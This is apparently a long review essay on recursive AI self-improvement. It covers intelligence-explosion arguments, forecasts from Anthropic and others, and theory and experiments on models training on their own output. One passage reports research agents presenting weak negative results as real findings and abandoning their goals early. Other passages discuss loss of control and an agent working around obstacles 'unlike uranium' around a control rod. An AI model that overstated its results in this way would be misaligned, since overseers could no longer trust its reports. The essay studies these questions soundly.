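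Another obstacle is reliability. An agent that scores 70 percent on a test might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, in which case a company can give it those. Or it might fail at random 30 percent of the time on any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team measured models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This is evidence against the view that companies can easily make money by getting models to do dependably what they already do sometimes.

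Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement, like other advances in AI, to change the economy slowly. Even if a company achieved it in the laboratory, regulation, outdated computer systems and reliance on professional know-how that nobody has written down would still slow its adoption. Narayanan also thinks that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement. So Narayanan agrees with the optimists that large gains don't need superintelligence, but expects those gains to take longer.

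Unlike electricity, AI can help redesign the workplaces that adopt it, which weakens the comparison. It can write the software that connects it to old systems and draft the new procedures, and new firms have no old systems to replace. AI companies have already changed quickly, as Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research shows. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automated workforce of each leading laboratory will grow into the hundreds of thousands within a year or two. But an AI laboratory is about the easiest place to make such changes. A delay of decades seems plausible for hospitals and building sites, and much less so for firms whose whole product is software.

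Even in the laboratories, people still choose the goals. In a November 2026 essay, Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Salvaggio argues that every loop replaces human judgement with an automatic signal, and the system gets better at whatever that signal can measure. Coding and mathematics have good signals, which explains the recent progress there, but that progress doesn't show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Like Lambert, Salvaggio expects copies of one model to converge, and compares a closed loop of them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

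Salvaggio relies on an experiment that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave the research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, one question per agent, with six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a top conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

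The two agents proposed ideas close to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of these faults during the work, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in nearly all the same ways.

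The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Narayanan and Kapoor also helped to run the study, so it isn't independent support for their framework. The standard was also high, since the human authors had spent months on the same questions. The experiment is decent evidence that mid-2026 agents could not replace a researcher, but it provides little evidence about how much they speed one up. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled comes from a company where people still set the direction. Salvaggio's question is about autonomy, but a loop that includes people can still produce large gains.

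Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, and a run of acceptances would badly weaken Salvaggio's case. Narayanan's prediction will take longer to check. If he is right, a company could announce a model that had built its own successor, and output per worker elsewhere would still barely move for years while people shifted from producing work to evaluating it. Chollet offers a simpler test, which is whether AI can do a whole job from start to finish. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes him as saying that AI still can't do this for a single job from 2022, not even translation or customer support. If machines took over whole occupations outside the AI companies within two or three years of a new model's release, that would be very hard to reconcile with the claim that such changes take decades.

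## The case that self-improvement will not stop short of superintelligence

Slow adoption could delay AI's effects on hospitals and building sites for decades, but AI companies would meanwhile keep using their models to build better ones. Some researchers think this will lead to superintelligence within a few years of AI becoming good at AI research. If they are right, the world will have useful AI without superintelligence only briefly.

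### Good's argument

The original argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at this than the people who designed it, and could presumably design a machine better than itself. That machine could do the same, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

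The conclusion doesn't follow, because the improvements might shrink. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs one that scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before, so the next machines score 115 and 117.5. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none reaches 120. An explosion also requires that machines get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find.

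Good's argument also starts from a machine that already outclasses everyone, so it can't show that merely useful AI leads to such a machine. Later versions start from AI that is only about as good at AI research as current human researchers.

### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned the missing premise into a question about returns on investment. An AI system thinks, uses the results to improve itself, and then thinks again. The outcome depends on how much each round improves the system.

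Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1. Fermi let k reach 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because the reaction depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that come out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

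For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement produces. If k stays at 0.5, each improvement that people make eventually yields 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or twice the original gain. At 0.9 the total is ten times the original gain, and at 1 or above it keeps growing until something else limits it. A loop can therefore be very valuable without exploding, but a company that wants larger gains will keep trying to raise k, and it may not know how close k is to 1.

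Yudkowsky sketches three possible futures. In the "fizzle", improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work put in. With base-10 logarithms, for example, 100 units of work yield 2 units of improvement, and adding those 2 units to the work raises the yield to only 2.009. In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy without any single system pulling ahead. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted an economy that doubles in size every month to every year. In the "explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. One system could then improve enormously by rewriting its software or getting access to more computers, without waiting for a new chip factory.

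Yudkowsky argues for an intelligence explosion partly from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he concludes that greater intelligence did not become exponentially harder to reach. People later invented agriculture, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI system could use its inventions to improve itself in these ways. Yudkowsky adds that a capable agent looks for a way around an obstacle, unlike uranium in a reactor, which cannot work around a control rod.

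Yudkowsky himself calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It is weak evidence about software because natural selection did not act on a language model that had already learned from much of the world's text.

Critics' main objection is diminishing returns. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026), a futurist and novelist, argues that today's feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, because keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has. The essay's claim that there was no sign of runaway acceleration may be out of date, because it appeared in September 2026, before METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. But a loop with k well below 1 could produce that doubling, which is not itself runaway acceleration.

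### An explosion without new chips

Many people who doubt an intelligence explosion point to hardware, because even a brilliant AI system can't build a chip factory in a week. Eth and Davidson (2025) try to answer this objection in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by assuming that the stock of chips never grows. They ask what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers and engineers but could improve only software, which includes training methods, model designs and data.

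Automation would first produce a huge workforce. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but copies of an AI researcher could run in parallel and add the equivalent of millions more, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the research institute GovAI's summary of a September 2026 paper. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper with others, including scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*.

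A large workforce would speed up progress but would not by itself keep it accelerating. Eth and Davidson's case for continued acceleration relies on a feedback loop between software and labour. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the doubled workforce finishes it in three-quarters of the time. Successive doublings might then take 12 months, 9 months and just under 7 months. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the intervals lengthen to 12, 18 and 27 months, so the explosion never starts.

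Eth and Davidson assess which case is more realistic by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing power needed to run an image-recognition system at a given accuracy fell by a factor of 18, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They find that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown across several areas of AI and computer science. They therefore think the first fully automated research systems could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months.

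Their historical data have a serious weakness, because the researchers improving software also had a rapidly growing supply of computing power for testing their ideas. Nobody has observed what a growing number of researchers achieves with a fixed number of chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. That works well for small experiments, but less well if ideas that succeed in a small model must also be tested in a very large one, because the largest models keep getting larger.

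Training time is another obstacle, since a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson again expect better algorithms to shorten it. But if companies use the efficiency gains to train bigger models, as they often have, training time won't shrink much.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that recent economic models of self-improvement often describe an "efficiency explosion", in which the same kind of AI researcher becomes ever cheaper to run. Running a million copies of a competent researcher isn't the same as having one who is far cleverer than any human. But the paper treats such models as something of a lower bound, because the copies could also work on making their successors cleverer.

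### What Anthropic reports

In an essay for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark look for signs that AI is moving toward building its own successor without people, which they call recursive self-improvement. Apart from the amount of code Claude writes and its skill at speeding up training programs, their main evidence concerns research.

In one experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The researchers measured success on a scale from 0 percent, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100 percent, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents proposed and ran their own experiments, shared their findings, and reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written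 the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to try next. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

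Critics reply that choosing the right problem is the most important part of research. Favaro and Clark accept that nobody knows whether current training methods can produce that ability, but they argue that it may matter less than people think. Great ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Progress would still accelerate if people set the direction and Claude did everything else. But at Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

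Favaro and Clark accept that progress could stall, but they expect major changes even then. They predict that today's models will increasingly let a 100-person company do the work of a 1,000-person one. They think a stall is unlikely because none of the trends they measure has started to flatten.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions, which is a good reason to want outside checks on its internal data. Salvaggio notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public in November, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. But this interest doesn't explain why the company also warns that people might lose control of such systems, since that warning could deter investors.

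### Clark's forecast

In *Import AI 455*, published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that there is a better than 60 percent chance that a leading model will train its successor without human help by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026). He put the chance at 30 percent by the end of 2027 and expected smaller models to do it first.

Clark's case rests on many tests of separate research skills. In CORE-Bench, an AI system tries to reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. In PostTrainBench, AI systems try to improve small language models by training them further. The best scored 25 to 28 percent in April 2026, compared with 51 percent for versions of the same models trained by human experts. Clark concludes that AI can already automate much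 of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but is less sure about research.

Clark has doubts about AI's creativity. He considers it a slightly bad sign that, after ten years, no more impressive machine insight had replaced Move 37, a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. If no model builds its own successor by the end of 2028, Clark will take that as evidence of a "fundamental deficiency" in current methods that people will have to fix.

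AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, which weakens this doubt but doesn't remove it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs this less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company can use a recipe that makes training cheaper even if nobody can explain it. Current models are well suited to trying thousands of recipes and combining ideas from neighbouring fields.

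Patel's point is persuasive for improvements that researchers can test quickly. But much can still go wrong when the goal is vaguer, as in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, where human researchers gave Claude's papers two clear rejections.

### From AI research to everything else

An AI system that transformed AI research might in principle remain a specialist, as chess programs have. But its specialty would be making other AI systems, and it could make more general ones.

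Developers might now need a separate training run at each laboratory to help the biologist looking for macrophages. But suppose an automated researcher, working only on coding problems, found a training method that let models learn a new task from ten examples instead of ten thousand. The researcher wouldn't need to know any biology, but the next model could use the method to learn the biologist's task, and then a lawyer's or a video editor's. The transformer is a precedent. Its inventors tested it mainly on translation, and developers now use it in models that write software and prove theorems.

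Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes this spillover argument in *Quickly, There's No Time* using terms from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group distinguishes a "superhuman AI researcher", which may be good at little else, from a "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz thinks the first would quickly lead to the second because people could use it to build better AI. Favaro and Clark also expect the research skills to transfer, allowing such systems to begin transforming other sciences.

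The best objection to this case is based on how companies now train models. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry, already worth about $10 billion, that builds practice environments for AI agents one task at a time. To teach a model about buying foreign companies with borrowed money, for example, a supplier hires an expert in such deals to create realistic documents, spreadsheets and rules for judging success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments. If progress keeps depending on them, a superhuman AI researcher would still need experts from every field, and the resulting AI would be "jagged", brilliant at some tasks and poor at others.

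AI agents can also speed up the building of these environments, and invertedpassion expects them to. But somebody still has to know what good work looks like, and in management or teaching the results may take years to appear. If skills spread slowly between fields, we would expect to see a model that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job. Seeing such a model does not rule out a more general learning method, which the spillover argument needs. If AI improved greatly in fields for which nobody had built training environments, that would be strong evidence that it had found such a method.

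### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. Mowshowitz adds that this could be wrong if the estimates are mistaken, a bottleneck appears, or the results matter less than expected.

Nine days later, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. If nobody slows development, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also warned that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. When progress is accelerating, a small error in the estimated acceleration can change the predicted date by a lot.

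The claim that there are no clear bottlenecks is the weakest part of this reading. Mowshowitz acknowledges that Anthropic's redactions from METR's report included the analysis of various bottlenecks. A bottleneck might also appear only after AI has taken over most of the work around it, as happened with code review at Anthropic.

Superintelligence doesn't require an explosion. In an introduction to Naam's essay, the economics blogger Noah Smith is agnostic about whether self-improvement will accelerate into one, but he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon either way. On this view, a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself would only delay superintelligence, because companies would keep adding chips, data and researchers. The delay could still be long if those inputs became too expensive before AI learned to do the work that is hard to check.

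## Whether a model can learn anything from its own output

A basic theorem of information theory seems to support the sceptics, because it implies that a model can't learn anything about the world from text it wrote itself.

### The data-processing inequality

The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a witness writes down how a fair coin landed, the note carries one bit about the coin. A photocopy carries at most one bit, and less if it is smudged. The data-processing inequality is the general rule that if X can influence Z only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

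The text a model writes can't contain more information about the world than its training data did, and the same limit applies to a successor trained on that text. If nothing in the data gives a clue to the population of some village, a million rounds of self-training won't reveal it.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) adds an argument about the simplest loop, in which a successor R learns to predict text sampled from a model Q. R's average loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖R). H(Q) is the randomness of Q's output, which R can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q and is zero only when they match, so the successor with the lowest average loss is an exact copy of Q.

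A model trained on a finite sample of its own output is slightly worse than a copy of itself. If each generation adopts the frequencies in N samples from the last one, the chance that two random answers differ falls on average by a fraction 1/N each round, because a rare answer missing from one sample never returns. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) also finds that pure self-training is neutral in expectation. It attributes the sharpening seen in practice to shortcuts, mostly to training twice on the same samples and partly to leaving out improbable tokens when sampling.

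Zenil and colleagues conclude that a self-training loop needs a criterion of success other than resemblance to the current model. That seems right, but most self-training methods already have one, because they filter or score the model's output before training on it.

### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality counts all the information in something, however hard it is to extract. Zenil and colleagues, who are sceptics, illustrate this with a list that contains a single 1 among zeros. Suppose the list has 1,024 entries. The whole list shows where the 1 is, which is 10 bits of information. A reader who has time for only 512 entries learns 5.5 bits on average, and can raise that to 10 by reading the rest, although the list hasn't changed. Similarly, a model that answers a question correctly once in fifty tries already contains the answer, but someone who asks only once probably won't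 see it.

Computation can also make implied information explicit. AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules and a fairly short learning program, without any human games, and stored what it learned in megabytes of weights. Everything it learned follows from the rules, so by the usual measures it gained almost no information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that those measures are wrong here because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

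Their alternative measures how much structure an observer with limited time can learn from data. Among all programs that can model the data within a set time limit, they pick the one with the smallest total of program length and expected bits still needed to specify the data. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity. The expected number of remaining bits is the time-bounded entropy. Those bits look random to that observer, even if an observer with more time could predict them.

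Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation can create such structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that all update at once, each based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. They ran three update rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 gave repetitive patterns that the models learned almost immediately. The models made no progress on rule 30, so its output was all entropy and no structure. On rule 54 they kept improving as they got more computing power. The three rules are about equally simple and took the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much structure for the models to learn. That structure may still not be useful, because epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, not whether that structure helps with any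 particular task.

The objection is therefore strong for facts and weak for mathematics. The inequality doesn't prevent a model from finding a proof by thinking, because the proof follows from axioms the model already has, but the village's population doesn't follow from anything the model has. Much paid work requires both reasoning and new facts. A tax adviser mainly reasons from known rules and a client's papers, whereas a doctor often needs new facts, such as the result of a blood test.

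### How a model can sharpen itself

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed theory of how a model could reach answers that it encodes but rarely outputs. The theory starts from the observation that scoring a response can be much easier than finding a good one. A model can quickly compute the probability of a complete response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is always fast.

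Greedy decoding, the usual shortcut for finding a model's most probable response, takes the most probable token at each step, but it can miss that response. Suppose a response starts with A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent. Ten equally likely continuations follow A, so each complete response has a probability of 6 percent. One continuation follows B 90 percent of the time, so that complete response has a probability of 36 percent. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a 6 percent response.

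In the theory, the model scores its own responses with a self-reward, which needs no outside information. For a question x and a response y, the self-reward is log π(y|x), the logarithm of the probability that the original model π gives to the whole response. Other self-rewards would fit the same framework, such as grades that a model gives its own work or votes among its answers, but the proofs cover only this one.

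The goal is a model that nearly always gives the response with the highest self-reward. Formally, a model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of questions, it assigns a probability of at least 1 − δ to the original model's most probable response. In practice, a probability above one half is enough, because greedy decoding then finds that response.

Huang and colleagues analyse two families of algorithms for reaching this target. One uses supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on chosen examples. A developer samples N responses to each question, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and trains the model on it. The model then gives in one try a response that used to take N tries, so the developer runs the search once instead of every time somebody asks a question.

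The other family uses reinforcement learning to raise the self-reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The ideal result is a model whose probabilities are proportional to π raised to the power 1 + 1/β. At β = 1, this means squaring every probability and rescaling them to sum to 1. If one response starts at 40 percent and twelve others at 5 percent each, the first rises to 84 percent, and a smaller β moves it closer to 100 percent. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) connects the same distribution to methods that change how answers are sampled without changing the model's weights.

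What each family can achieve depends on coverage, because a method that learns from samples can't reinforce a response it has never drawn. Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient C as the average, over questions, of one divided by the probability of the most probable response. If that probability is always 40 percent, C is 2.5. If it is 40 percent for 99 percent of questions and 0.01 percent for the rest, C is about 102, so a few hard questions can account for most of the sampling required.

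Any method that only samples responses and checks their probabilities provably needs, in the worst case, a number of samples at least proportional to C. Fine-tuning reaches that limit, apart from minor factors, by drawing roughly C/ε responses per question. A variant that draws more responses only for the questions that need them can beat it.

Reinforcement learning needs only two responses per question, but its guarantee requires a stricter form of coverage and a clear margin between the most probable response and the runner-up. If their probabilities are 30.0 and 29.9 percent, their rewards are almost equal and training can barely separate them. Adding a bonus for exploring unusual responses can remove the dependence on C. With this bonus, reinforcement learning needs a manageable number of samples in one simple class of models where fine-tuning could need exponentially many, though that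 class is very different from a real language model.

None of these theorems shows that the most probable response is correct. Huang and colleagues assume that it is useful, and support this with experiments on seven models, in which correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. Even where that holds, sharpening doesn't lead far beyond what the original model could already produce, because no practical amount of sampling is likely to find a response that the model would write once in a trillion tries.

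### The generation-verification gap

Asking a model to grade its own answers may draw on more of its knowledge than using only the probability it assigns to them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the change in accuracy when a model's answers are filtered or reweighted by its own grades. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 40 are right. If its grading passes 80 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones, 32 right and 18 wrong answers remain. Accuracy rises from 40 to 64 percent, so the gap is 24 percentage points. If the grading passed the same share of right and wrong answers, the gap would be zero.

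The relative gap is the absolute gap divided by the room for improvement, here 24 out of 60 points, or 40 percent. Song and colleagues found that on mathematics problems, when the models explained their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew with the computing power used in pretraining. Each tenfold increase in computing power seemed to add about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no such trend. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and the ones it still makes are harder to spot.

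The smallest models gained nothing from grading themselves. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also finds a size threshold. Small models often changed right answers to wrong ones when trying to correct them, while models with 12 billion or more weights came closer to the results of training with a perfect checker. But the paper cites other researchers who have improved models with as few as 1.5 billion weights, so the threshold probably depends on the task and the model family.

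Some tasks offer almost no gap at any model size. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model that Song and colleagues tested was right 41 percent of the time, and grading its own answers added less than one percentage point. A model that never learned a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, grading raised the same model's accuracy from 9 to 26 percent. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing, even though checking a sudoku is easy in principle. These results fit the data-processing argument, because a sudoku solution follows from the puzzle, while a trivia answer doesn't follow from the question.

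A gap can also exist on tasks that have no automatic check. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models compare pairs of responses on open-ended tasks such as fiction. After training on those comparisons, a model with 0.6 billion weights beat its original version 55 percent of the time, and one with 14 billion did so 75 percent of the time. This is encouraging for office work, which seldom has clear-cut right answers.

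The gap tends to close as a model trains on its own filtered answers. In the example with 100 answers, training on the 50 that passed produces a model that is right 64 percent of the time. But its remaining mistakes are the kind that pass its grading, so filtering again removes few of them unless the grading improves too. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap was almost gone after two or three rounds.

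### When the majority is right, and when it is wrong

Voting is the simplest form of self-reward. The model samples many answers to a question and is rewarded for giving the most common one. Small differences in the starting probabilities can decide whether this helps or harms. Suppose the right answer to a question has a probability of 40 percent and twelve wrong answers have 5 percent each. With enough samples, the right answer will almost always win the vote, and training will reinforce it. On another question, the right answer has 20 percent, one wrong answer has 30 percent, and ten other wrong answers have 5 percent each. Here the 30 percent answer will almost always win, and training will reinforce the error.

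*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives what happens when training rewards the majority answer. If that answer has probability p, one ideal round of training raises it to pe^(1/β) / (pe^(1/β) + 1 − p), so each round multiplies the answer's odds by e^(1/β). The table sets that factor to 2 and tracks the probability of the right answer. Its last column replaces the vote with an outside check that always rewards the right answer.

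| Rounds | Starts at 40%, vote | Starts at 20%, vote | Starts at 20%, outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 57% | 15% | 33% |
| 2 | 73% | 11% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% | 6% | 67% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 89% |
| 10 | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 99.6% |

Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initial majority answer still approaches 100 percent, provided that this answer stays the majority and training keeps making it more likely. According to *Co-RL* (2026), when only two answers are possible, accuracy rises if it starts above one half and falls if it starts below.

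Sampling more answers doesn't make a majority vote more accurate when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this error from bad luck in a small sample, which more samples do fix. On the question where the model initially gives the right answer 20 percent of the time, that answer would beat the most likely one by luck in about 7 percent of votes with 100 samples, and almost never with 1,000.

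The harm can also be hard to notice at first. If the developer sharpens by squaring every probability instead of by voting, the probability of the right answer on that question rises from 20 to 26 percent, because squaring takes probability away from the scattered mistakes. But raising the probabilities to the fifth power lowers it to 12 percent. Sharpening also leaves fewer right answers for a checker to find. Before training, at least one of ten attempts is right 89 percent of the time, but after five rounds of voting, this falls to 18 percent.

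All this describes training on a single question, but companies train on many at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that in a typical batch a question's own vote accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to it. Mistakes that differ from question to question mostly cancel out, while the habits behind right answers add up. The model can therefore improve on questions where its majority answer was wrong, as it did on 13 of 66 hard problems it had not trained on. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality because the good habits were already in the weights.

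Mistakes don't cancel out when they have something in common. A model relying on an outdated tax rule, for example, would make the same mistake for every client. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20 percent of the correct rewards at random, training still pushed the model in the right direction on average. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on response length, agreement with the right direction fell from 1 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relation. Even without a shared mistake, training on true answers gave better final results than training on votes.

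### Where outside information gets in

As Zenil and colleagues argue, a loop is closed if nothing other than the model can show that the model is wrong. A loop can therefore run without people and still be open.

Software tests and proof checkers can check a model's output with little computation. In calculus, for example, finding a formula for an integral can be very hard, but a computer can check a proposed formula by comparing numerical values at a few points. A proof checker adds no facts about the world, only verdicts that don't depend on the model's confidence. A software test does add facts, because whoever wrote it knew what the program was supposed to do.

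A pass-or-fail verdict provides one bit of information when both outcomes are equally likely, and less otherwise. If 1 percent of attempts pass, the average verdict provides 0.08 bits, so a model learns slowly from problems that are far too hard for it, however good the checker is.

Experiments supply facts that thinking alone cannot, such as how a patient responds to a drug. Users also supply facts that were not in the training text, as when a programmer rejects a change or a customer points out that a delivery address is wrong. These corrections cost the developer little, but users also approve of wrong answers that look good. New human text can also serve as a check if the developer hides the next passage and rewards the model for predicting it.

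Outside data can still correct a model's errors when it makes up a very small share of the training data. In a simple model by Zenil and colleagues, each generation trains on a mix of outside data and its predecessor's output. If the outside share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, 99 rounds remove 99 percent of the original error, even though the share has fallen to 1 percent by then. If the share shrinks faster, such as to a quarter, a ninth and then a sixteenth, half of the error is never removed.

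People who choose a model's training problems, such as contract disputes or tumour scans, tell it which skills are worth having, even if the model produces every answer itself. A model that also sets its own problems loses that guidance. In a system called R-Zero, one copy of a model writes questions and another answers them, and the writer gets the highest reward when about half of the answers to a question agree. Such questions are sensible practice, but the "right" answer is again decided by majority vote. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a small model, and found that accuracy peaked in the fourth round and later declined. Another system, Absolute Zero, also sets its own problems, but these are programming problems, and it runs the code to find out which answers are right.

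## What experiments show about training on a model's own output

An automatic checker gives a model outside information, so reinforcement learning could in principle teach the model new skills. Researchers have tested this mostly by counting the problems a model can solve before and after training.

### More ability or more reliability

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With k = 1 it shows how reliable the model is, and with a large k it shows roughly what the model can do at all.

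To reduce the effect of luck on the estimate, researchers draw n answers, where n is larger than k, and count how many are right, c. They then compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), the chance that at least one of k answers picked at random from the n is right. With 2 right answers out of 10, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78 percent.

Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) solves the first 30 percent of the time and the second 2 percent of the time. Further training raises the success rate on the first problem to 95 percent and lowers it on the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16 to 47.5 percent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only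 the first.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. It compared Qwen and Llama models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when given a single attempt, but the original models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, than its trained version did. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

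With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck after nonsensical reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in a school-level set, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of software tests. The base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

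These results fit the redistribution view well. A customer who asks one question gets one answer, and usually can't pick the right one out of 256. So a rise from 26 to 42 percent on a single attempt can be worth a lot, even if the model hasn't learned to solve any new problems. Single-attempt accuracy also has plenty of room to improve. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and each left it more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

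Distillation gave a different result. A small Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did better than its base version at every k. The small model gained abilities this way, but only ones that DeepSeek-R1 already had.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the lost abilities to problems that a base model solves only rarely. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time and training draws eight attempts, all eight fail 92 percent of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. Training on other problems can also make the model lose the rare solution. The paper proposes sharpening the model only where it produces enough right answers, and keeping it close to its original behaviour elsewhere. In a test with 3,000 problems, ordinary training lost solutions to some of the rarely solved ones, while this method preserved them.

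### Moving the limit with a teacher

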